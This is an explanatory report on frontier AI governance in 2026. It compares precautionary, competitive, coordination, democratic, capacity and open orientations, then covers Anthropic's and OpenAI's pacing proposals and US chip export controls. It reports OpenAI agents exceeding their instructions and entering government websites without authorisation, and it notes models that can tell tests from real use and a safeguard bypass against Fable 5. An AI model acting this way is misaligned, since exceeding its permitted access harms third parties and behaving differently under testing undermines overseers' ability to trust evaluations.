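# Six policy orientations toward frontier AI compared: precautionary, competitive, coordination-based, democratic, capacity-based and open

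## The six orientations and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can write code, summarise documents and answer scientific questions, whereas older software did one job. Developers train these models by running enormous numbers of calculations over large collections of data. The computing power this takes, including the specialised chips that supply it, is usually called "compute". Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model.

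People disagree about how to govern these models partly because of the technology itself. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. Very few organisations can afford to compete, so a handful of companies make decisions that affect everyone else. These companies also keep much of what they know about their training data and internal tests private.

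Frontier models' abilities also change faster than legislatures act. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tests these models on hacking exercises of graded difficulty. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. About a year later, one model succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

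Evidence of harm arrives more slowly. It is solid for some risks, such as AI-generated fraud, but for others it consists of laboratory studies and modelling. Tests before release do not reliably predict what happens afterwards, and some models can distinguish tests from real use. Governments that act early may therefore entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". No single government can see the whole problem, because the chain from model to compute to application to deployment crosses borders. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on control of the frontier, no organisation holds all of it.

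The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no specific policy recommendations. Readers could accept all its findings and still not know what to do, because that depends on what they want to protect first.

### Six first concerns

An orientation is a family of policy positions that share a first concern. The table compares six of them on five points.

| Orientation | First concern | Worst failure | Who should decide | Main instruments | Cost accepted |
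|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary | Preventing severe or irreversible harm | A dangerous model spreads and nobody can take it back | Safety experts and regulators with power to stop a release | Proof of safety before release, capability thresholds, pacing, pauses | Later benefits, and some restrictions that prove needless |
| Competitive | Staying ahead of a rival state, usually China | The rival gets a decisive capability first | National security officials and leading domestic companies | Chip export controls, rapid building, light domestic rules, preemption | Less time for safety work and a tenser rivalry |
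| Coordination-based | Agreement between states | A race that no state can leave alone | Governments acting jointly, with shared technical bodies | Talks, incident channels, treaties, verification | Slow bargaining and some reliance on a rival's word |
| Democratic | Public accountability | A few people choose for everyone and nobody can remove them | Legislatures, courts and the affected public | Statutes, disclosure, independent audits, public participation | Slower decisions, sometimes worse ones on technical points |
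| Capacity-based | The ability to carry out rules | Rules on paper that nobody can check or enforce | Public bodies with skilled staff | Testing institutes, hiring, funding, reporting duties | Public money, and weaker limits while institutions grow |
| Open | Broad access to models and knowledge | A few companies or states control the technology | Researchers, developers and users in many places | Open-weight releases, shared tools, access to compute | Some misuse that nobody can monitor or reverse |

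A capability threshold is a level of tested ability that triggers stricter safeguards or a stop. Pacing means slowing capability gains, without halting them, so that safety work can keep up. Preemption means that a federal law or policy overrides state laws on the same subject.

The last column probably separates people more sharply than the first. Almost everyone wants to avoid a catastrophe, keep their country secure and hold powerful people to account, but they disagree about what to give up for which goal. Because the goals are shared, one person can hold several of the six orientations, and a single proposal can draw on most of them. The 2025 paper *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* combines national regulation with an international agency, an agreement on secure chips and a US-led allied partnership that would eventually conduct frontier training itself.

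### A model that finds software flaws

Suppose a company finishes a model that can find serious software flaws at scale. Defenders can use it to repair the flaws, but attackers can use it to exploit them.

Something very like this happened in April 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to a group of large technology firms and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It had no plans to offer the model to the general public.

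Advocates of precaution ask what the worst result of a release would be, and whether the developer has shown that its safeguards would prevent it. If it has not, the model should not be released. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, the software developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction sounded necessary because the industry needed time to prepare. This is a mild form of precaution that delays one product. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit, go much further in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They want states to build an "Off Switch", the technical and legal means to stop frontier development everywhere, and at some point to halt it worldwide, possibly for decades.

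Critics of the mild version can say that delay helps only to the extent that defenders use the time. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow step. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow, also matters. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models. That lowers the estimate of marginal risk somewhat, though finding a flaw that somebody has already described is easier than finding it first.

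From a competitive standpoint, the urgent question is who else will have such a model, and when. On this view, the company should equip friendly defenders, protect the weights and keep building, while the government should keep the model and the chips it depends on from rivals. The Financial Times opinion piece *China's own Mythos is coming* argues that American and allied cyber security depends on maximising the US lead over China. Supporters of this view disagree about whether Washington should run a national project or leave companies alone.

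The US government did use a competitive instrument that summer. On 12 June it issued an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (the same model with safety filters). Anthropic had to disable both for every customer, including American defenders. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that the government was worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and other public models could find them. If that account is right, officials used an instrument designed for competition to address a precautionary concern, and it was poorly suited. By October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 to vetted security professionals.

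Advocates of coordination focus on the dangers that rivals share. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, took Mythos as a sign that the United States and China should open a government dialogue on AI risk. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report* and whom many would consider precautionary, drew a similar lesson in the April news report *Anthropic’s Mythos cybersecurity capabilities require urgent international cooperation* (2026). The obvious objection is that Anthropic lists China among the states behind attacks on critical infrastructure, so one party to the talks is a suspected attacker. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) therefore limit the agenda to exchanging technical practice on shared risks and exclude export controls from the talks.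 Other advocates of coordination want binding treaties.

A democrat, in the sense used here, asks who gave Anthropic the right to choose. Its staff decided which parts of the world's infrastructure would be defended first, and the people who depend on the rest had no say. The public could not tell how often Mythos raised false alarms. Schneier on Security proposes independent audits, mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers. Just Security makes a legal objection, that a government had to rely on a company's goodwill. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* objects that the people who assess AI's risks in the public interest were not included. The legal objection leads to a statute, while the objection about participation leads to giving those people a part in the decisions.

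The same test applies to officials. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* warns that a government can use access restrictions as political leverage over industry. The difficulty for all of these critics is time, because good regulation needs long consultation, as Schneier on Security concedes, and in April the flaws needed patching within weeks.

Capacity advocates ask whether anyone outside the company can check the claim, and whether anyone can act on it. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the claim by giving Mythos Preview a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which the institute estimated would take a human 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. Because the simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, the institute would not say whether the model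 could break into well-defended systems. A minister can plan around a finding like that more easily than around a company's statement that its model is dangerous. But a test cannot block a release by itself, and the decision to withhold the model remained Anthropic's. Capacity advocates also have to choose whether to fund model testing first or the hospitals and utilities that must install the patches.

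The open orientation is concerned with who gets to defend themselves. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues in *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) that the power of Mythos came from the whole system around the model, which others can build. The company therefore expects attackers to gain similar capabilities and says defenders everywhere need tools of the same class. It later needed such tools itself when it investigated an intrusion into its own systems. Restrictions on an Anthropic model blocked the work, so the team switched to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing laboratory Z.ai. The team ran it on its own machines, so stolen passwords in the logs never left the premises. ORF America's *Why OpenAI's Hugging Face Hack is Part of a Wider Problem* describes the episode.

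The counterargument is that attackers benefit from the same properties. Nobody can recall an open-weight model or monitor how people use it, and its safeguards are easier to remove, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Openness also has degrees. Hugging Face itself advises against fully autonomous agents, and some people who want far more information about Mythos do not ask for its general release.

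Anthropic does not fit into a single row of the table. It held back a model on precautionary grounds and wrote in the same announcement that the US and its allies must keep a "decisive lead" in AI. Two months later, it objected to the June directive and said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent statutory process.

### Other ways of sorting the positions

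*The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power*, by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, divides the AI debate into three groups. "Doomsayers" fear extinction, "reformers" fight present harms such as racist policing and biased hiring software, and "warriors" talk about national security and China. Doomsayers and warriors map fairly well onto the precautionary and competitive orientations, and reformers overlap with the democratic one. None of the three is an obvious fit for someone in the capacity-based orientation whose main worry is that the regulator cannot hire engineers.

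Writers on catastrophic risk have used a different scheme, which compares three global strategies. Under cooperative development, national and international rules favour trustworthy developers. Under strategic advantage, the United States or an allied coalition races to a dominant position. Under a global moratorium, states slow or stop frontier work together. The choice depends on estimates of how soon transformative AI will arrive and how hard alignment is, meaning getting a powerful system to do what its makers intend. If alignment is very hard, it hardly matters who wins the race, and a moratorium looks best. If alignment is easy and there is plenty of time, cooperative development looks best. Barnett and Scher instead use four scenarios and rate each for the risk of loss of control, misuse, war and harmful lock-in. They rate a US national project as high risk on everything except misuse.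 Such schemes are useful for comparing outcomes but offer little guidance on who may legitimately choose the strategy.

Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, classifies institutions rather than people. His five dimensions run from centralised to decentralised control, from robust to minimal enforcement, from adaptive to enduring rules, from private leadership to shared control, and from a broad to a targeted social scope. This is the best of these schemes for describing an existing law, but it is less useful for distinguishing people's motives. A strict licensing agency and a national race to build AI both sit at the centralised end, though their supporters may want opposite things.

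Sorting by first concern separates those two. It also treats capacity and openness as separate orientations, which matters because there are real gaps in capacity. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which assesses governance readiness, finds that evaluation, verification and accountability are among the weaker areas and that high-income countries are better prepared.

The sixfold division leaves out a good deal, most obviously money. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, also counts six groups in American politics, but hers are coalitions with donors, including a "Tech Right" and "AI Populists", and she reports that AI-focused political committees spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms. The table doesn't show whether a first concern is sincere or convenient. The division also leaves out forecasts, so two people with identical values may end up in different rows because one expects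 alignment to be easy. Because the subject is frontier AI, the present-day harms that concern reformers are included only under accountability.

The six orientations differ in kind. Preventing catastrophe is an end, while capacity is closer to a means, since precautionary and competitive regulators both need competent staff. The table gives each orientation equal space, but it doesn't show how many people hold each one. One study approaches that question by sorting responses to a public consultation by worldview.

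## Slowing frontier development: the pacing proposals of 2026

In the autumn of 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, which compete to build the most capable AI models, both asked for limits on how fast such models improve. Their proposals rest on precautionary reasoning that predates AI, but they are milder than many advocates of precaution would like.

### The argument for precaution and Sunstein's objection

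Some harms are permanent. Nobody can undo the theft of a model's weights, and people who lost control of a system more capable than themselves might not get a second chance. The odds of losing control are also unknown. Insurers can estimate the risk of a flood from past floods, but nobody has yet lost control of a superhuman AI, and guesses by people who study the question range from well under one per cent to more than half. Safety work also lags behind capability. Developers can check whether a model writes good code far more easily than whether it will behave when nobody is watching. Advocates of precaution conclude that waiting for proof of danger means waiting too long. They argue that developers should have to show that a system is safe enough before going further, because they know it best and profit from it.

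Lawyers and environmentalists have argued about this reasoning for decades under the name of the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong versions. The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, contains a weak version, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. This lets regulators act while still weighing the costs. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists wrote in 1998, is stronger because it puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. The strictest form of the strong version forbids the activity until someone has shown it to be safe. The weak version is enough to justify a law that makes AI companies report incidents, but a ban on training until scientists agree that it is safe requires the strong one.

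The best-known objection comes from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that delay carries risks too, so a strong precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids the precaution along with the activity. A country that gives up nuclear power, for example, may burn more coal, and people die from the smoke. For AI, the obvious risk of delay is slower medical progress. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentions in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone in that position in 2026 could reasonably ask whether a two-year slowdown would make a cure come too late for them.

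The usual reply is that the two losses differ in size and kind. A late cure still helps everyone who falls ill afterwards, while an extinction leaves nobody to help. Sunstein himself accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that regulators still count what their precautions cost. A rough inequality makes the trade clearer. Suppose a year's delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by Δp, the catastrophe would cost L, and a year without the benefits costs c. Then the delay is worth having if

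Δp × L > c.

If L is enormous, a tiny Δp is enough. But Δp is zero if developers waste the year, and negative if a less careful developer uses it to take the lead. Since 2023, much of the argument about slowing AI has been about Δp.

### From the 2023 letter to the Superintelligence Statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the laboratories did not pause. The letter also said that developers should build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable,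 which is close to the strong principle.

Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 "made little sense", and he asks what anyone would have done with the extra months. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In terms of the inequality, he puts Δp near zero. Supporters of the letter could answer that governments and testing bodies also needed time, because institutions take years to build regardless of what the models can do. Amodei's argument is about laboratory work and mostly does not address that point.

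The institute's next large appeal, the Superintelligence Statement of October 2025, dropped the time limit. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. The ban would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that superintelligence could be developed safely and controllably. The scientific condition is the strong precautionary principle almost word for word. The public support condition comes from the democratic orientation, and could keep the ban in place even if superintelligence were perfectly safe.

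In 2023 Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence warning about extinction, which committed them to no specific action. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, reports in *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025) that he offered the new statement to the head of every American frontier company and none signed. He uses the statement to divide people who worry about AI into two camps. Members of Camp A think superintelligence is inevitable, because of market competition, weak regulation or China, and conclude that their own company or country should build it first. Members of Camp B think racing towards it is bad whoever wins, because nobody could control the result or because it would strip people of power. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B wants binding standards like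 those for medicines, which a company may not sell until independent experts have approved the trials.

Several people who commented on the post disliked being sorted into camps. One favoured seeking global coordination while preparing for rushed development in case it fails, and thought a relatively responsible developer should not stop alone. Another, who works at OpenAI, objected that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a prohibition would push development into secrecy. A third had signed the 2023 warning and would have accepted the scientific condition, but not the public one, because the public had once opposed smallpox vaccination and seat-belt laws. Camp B is also split between people who never want superintelligence and people who want it only once it is safe. Commenters from that camp replied that both groups would do the same things for the next several years.

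Views on racing do separate people who want different things, but the policy preferences that Tegmark attached to each camp have become less accurate. By the end of 2026, Amodei, who fits Camp A on most counts, was asking Congress for mandatory testing and for government power to block models.

### Amodei's essays of September and November

In the September essay, he said two things had changed his mind. First, AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI (recursive self-improvement), and capabilities had advanced much faster as a result since about that summer. Second, a group of OpenAI's agents had acted far outside their instructions, and he feared that a more capable group with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within six to twelve months. He also called current models "an almost endless gold mine" for research into what goes wrong. If a slowdown delayed critical abilities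 by even a year or two, and developers spent that time on alignment, he thought the risk would fall greatly, so he had raised his estimate of Δp.

He proposed three steps, which need not be taken strictly in order. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, as bank regulators sometimes do by placing supervisors inside banks. The evaluators could check the company's safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would seek coordination with authoritarian ones as far as anyone could verify compliance. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, but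 the other two steps depend on people outside the company.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation, with five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a public release, a training run or internal use that presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process.
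3. Outside evaluators work inside every frontier company with roughly an employee's access.
4. A speed limit prevents full recursive self-improvement.
5. Models that reach certain capability thresholds may not go into training or use unless safety and security have improved to match.

The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, as the investor and newsletter writer Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed and does not want compliance to protect a company from lawsuits.

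The speed limit is the newest idea of the five. Companies have used AI for years to filter data or make their chips' arithmetic more efficient, and nobody proposes to forbid that. At the other extreme, each model would build its successor without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei would draw the line by requiring a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait considerably. The wait would slow every cycle of development and let evaluators examine each new model before its work shapes the next one.

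Anthropic itself will wait 14 days as an experiment, with safety and security work exempt. It also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment and security and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models. According to Parekh, releases will resume once the company improves its filters against misuse.

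Amodei called the six-week delay "substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to twelve months. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports an estimate that supports his view. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about twelve weeks of progress in late 2025. But the delay covers only the pretraining of one model, and the rest of Anthropic's research continues.

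He still rejects a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build the technology first and that its benefits are large, and he believes that developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. A strict precautionary principle would put the burden of proof on the developer. His fifth principle partly does so, by requiring a company to show matching safety gains at each threshold, but his default is to continue, and somebody would have to persuade Anthropic before it stopped altogether.

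### Thresholds or compute limits

Amodei's fifth principle measures what a model can do. The main alternative is a cap on research compute, which would limit how much computing power a company may use to improve its AI, regardless of what the resulting models can do. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) writes that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, finds caps more promising than Amodei does.

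Capability thresholds target danger more directly than compute caps, since a model that cannot help anyone build a weapon is no worse for having used many chips. But somebody has to decide when a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough. Lifland thinks such contested judgements are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but still prefers a government that can block models to companies that judge themselves. Inspectors can check compliance with a compute cap without settling these disputes, by counting chips and reading electricity meters. However, a cap restricts harmless research as well as dangerous research, and it becomes less restrictive as researchers learn to do more with the same hardware.

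Despite its worries about AI, AI Futures has also published a post against pacing by safety case, the standard way of making developers prove safety. A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The group probably objects because a burden of proof works only if someone can judge the proof. If nobody can, the requirement either blocks every system or lets every system through, depending on who reads the document.

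### OpenAI's essay and its September pause

On the same Monday, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. They want AI companies to agree on two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and that these should loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each successive threshold.

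That is the strong precautionary principle applied in stages, and on paper it is as strict on developers as anything in Amodei's outline. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the essay doesn't specify the first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a consequence for breaking the rules. The Canadian education writer Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title as the essay, called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a bit harsh, since the essay does tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. Still, a company could endorse the whole essay without changing what it does. Amodei's outline would at least give the government the power to block a model.

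OpenAI proposes to measure progress by perplexity, a standard score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word) and assigns a probability to whatever actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁ to p_N, then

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ ).

A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and perfect prediction would score 1, so lower is better. OpenAI calls this measure its "closest approximation of model IQ". It takes little compute and is hard to dispute, at least if everyone uses the same text and divides it into tokens the same way. But a safety limit based on perplexity alone would have a serious gap, because companies now get much of a model's skill from training it to complete tasks after it has learned to predict text. That later training can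 make the model far more capable without improving its perplexity at all. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions, so the limit would need to include other tests.

The case for shared rules rests on OpenAI's experience of slowing down by itself. The company first paused some frontier training in August, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September it disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation, and it paused the training of its most advanced models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that this was its second pause in three months. The company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra,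 which its safety chief said "didn't quite meet the bar". Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, explains that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI meant to use the September pause to put those safeguards in place, which gave the time a purpose, something Amodei had found missing in 2023. Altman and Brockman say the pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they argue that without shared rules cautious companies fall behind. The episode can support either side. A frontier company stopped training its most advanced models without waiting for its competitors to agree, but only after its agents had misbehaved, and precautions are supposed to come before the harm.

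### How much time the proposals would buy

Lifland fully supports Amodei's first three principles and calls the waiting period promising, but disagrees with him about how much time safety research needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and hopes for an extra year or two. AI Futures thinks that many years of slowdown are necessary, and the American lead over China is much shorter than that. If AI Futures is right, a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, however well Congress designs it.

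The group therefore wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard for an international slowdown, for which several drafts exist. If the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei's objection about authoritarian states has some force against an indefinite pause but less against this plan, because it allows development to resume. The plan still risks several months of lead for the chance of an agreement.

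AI Futures also ran the proposals through its forecasting model. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) made a simpler calculation in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. With a 14-day wait per generation, the total delay would be 6 × 14 = 84 days, or 12 weeks. The table extends his calculation to the 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposes to require by law.

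| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Six waits added up (Häggström's method) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 84 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months | 360 to 540 days |

Häggström meant his figure to be generous. He assumes that nothing improves during the waits, and he suspects six generations is too many. In practice, researchers would keep working with the previous model, which probably explains much of why the forecasts are lower. The forecasts are medians with wide uncertainty, and for the longer wait they are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. Under the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland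 thinks is a slight underestimate.

If the forecasts are roughly right, Amodei's speed limit, at its initial setting, would provide only two to five months of the year or two he wanted. The rest would have to come from the agency's power to lengthen the wait or from the capability thresholds. Even by Häggström's generous calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days per generation would yield only about 12 to 18 months.

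Häggström concludes that Anthropic should stop. When the September essay came out, he compared the industry to a car doing 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow to 50. After the November essay, he changed the proposed speed to 85. He believes that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it, so he objects that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do too. People on his side of the debate call their position "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness".

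The weak point is the word "unilaterally". If the next company is a few months behind, a lone stop delays the frontier by about that long, and then another company takes the lead. Supporters have to rely on the second half of the slogan, the hope that a company abandoning its own product would shock governments and rivals into acting. Nobody has evidence on whether it would.

In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues against Anthropic's strategy of staying at the frontier. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier shows that good practices are possible and uses them to win recruits and customers, which pushes competitors to copy it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that the strategy works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz responds that Anthropic draws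 others into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practice. Because he believes even the best practice is inadequate, he thinks the safety gains do not justify the race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic could have pursued them from second place. He nevertheless agrees with Amodei on state laws and on liability.

More than 100 protesters made similar complaints outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters on 19 November, the day its shares began trading, and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement. Several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in the preceding months, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

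### Hype and self-interest

Other critics doubted the motive or the danger itself. Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella welcomed the September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, dissented, and officials in Washington then called the idea a hoax, according to Parekh. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the November proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

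Some facts support the suspicion of self-interest. Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that in September Anthropic was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A slower race benefits the company in the lead. The shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the training delay, eleven days after they began trading. Investors evidently did not expect the delay to do the company serious harm, but one day's price is weak evidence, and the shares had fallen below their offer price the week before.

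The details of the proposal fit this reading less well. Companies that want regulation to protect them usually ask for rules that burden small newcomers, a single national standard, and immunity if they comply. Amodei's rules would apply to Anthropic and its few peers, let states pass stricter rules, and leave companies open to lawsuits. The tighter export controls he also wants would hurt Chinese competitors, so the package partly serves Anthropic's interests, but a company seeking only protection would not have drafted it.

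Karpf, a political communication scholar, agrees that commercial competition pushes companies towards recklessness and that regulation can change this. He objects to the person setting the terms, whose writing he would take "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". This objection does not depend on proving bad faith. The November outline partly addresses it, since a government could block a model even if the developer protested. Until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic alone decides whether its wait lasts 14 days or 90, and whether its safety work in January is good enough to resume training.

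## Chip export controls on China

Advocates of the competitive orientation put Amodei's worry that authoritarian states might build the technology first above every other concern. They expect the country with the most capable AI to get better weapons, cyber operations and intelligence analysis, and to earn most of the profits. It would also write many of the rules, because countries tend to adopt the standards built into the products they buy. If AI speeds up AI research, even a small lead might grow until nobody could close it. On this reasoning, a domestic rule that delays American developers by six months lets Chinese developers, who are not bound by it, gain six months on them.

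The United States federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) is the official statement of this position. The White House published it that July under the title "Winning the Race". According to its introduction, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. At home, the administration proposed to limit AI funding for states whose rules it considered burdensome and to speed up permits for data centres. Abroad, it wanted to sell allies the full range of American AI technology, from chips to finished applications, so that they would not turn to rivals. It also wanted to deny adversaries advanced computing power by checking where chips end up, putting export controls on more of the components in chipmaking machines, and using tariffs against allies that sell China goods that American firms may not sell there.

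Under the same plan, the government would test frontier models, partly because dangers found in American models are likely to appear soon in adversaries' models. So people can put competition first without believing that AI is safe.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sets out the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and then disputes the payoffs. It argues that racing endangers the racer too, that the prize may be smaller than it looks, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. If the last claim is right, American policy is partly causing the behaviour it responds to. Supporters of competition can fairly reply that in 2017, years before the chip controls, Beijing announced its aim of leading the world in AI by 2030, although planning to lead an industry is different from racing to build superintelligence.

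### Controls and reversals, 2022 to 2026

The US government restricts exports of chips to China because so few companies can make them. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for AI, a Taiwanese company manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits.

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most powerful AI chips, and also restricted the tools for making advanced chips. The rule covered chips that were very fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections. In October 2023 Commerce dropped the connection test, so these chips needed licences too. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic than the H100 but had faster memory.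 Training a model depends mostly on arithmetic, while running a finished one depends heavily on memory speed, so the H20 was much better suited to running models than to training them.

The Trump administration required a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, about a week before the Action Plan came out, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged their own companies from buying the chip. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the revenue going to the government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it reviews each sale. The revenue share is hard to reconcile with the security argument for the controls, because taking a share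 of the revenue does not reduce the risk a chip poses.

### Whether to deny chips or sell them

These reversals reflect a disagreement between people who all want the United States to win.

Advocates of denying China chips treat compute as the one input it cannot easily replace. Chinese companies have plenty of engineers, data and electricity, but their chip factories lag. Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) that only well-enforced controls could keep China from getting millions of chips. These advocates expect every chip sold to China to be used to train a competitor's model or support a rival military.

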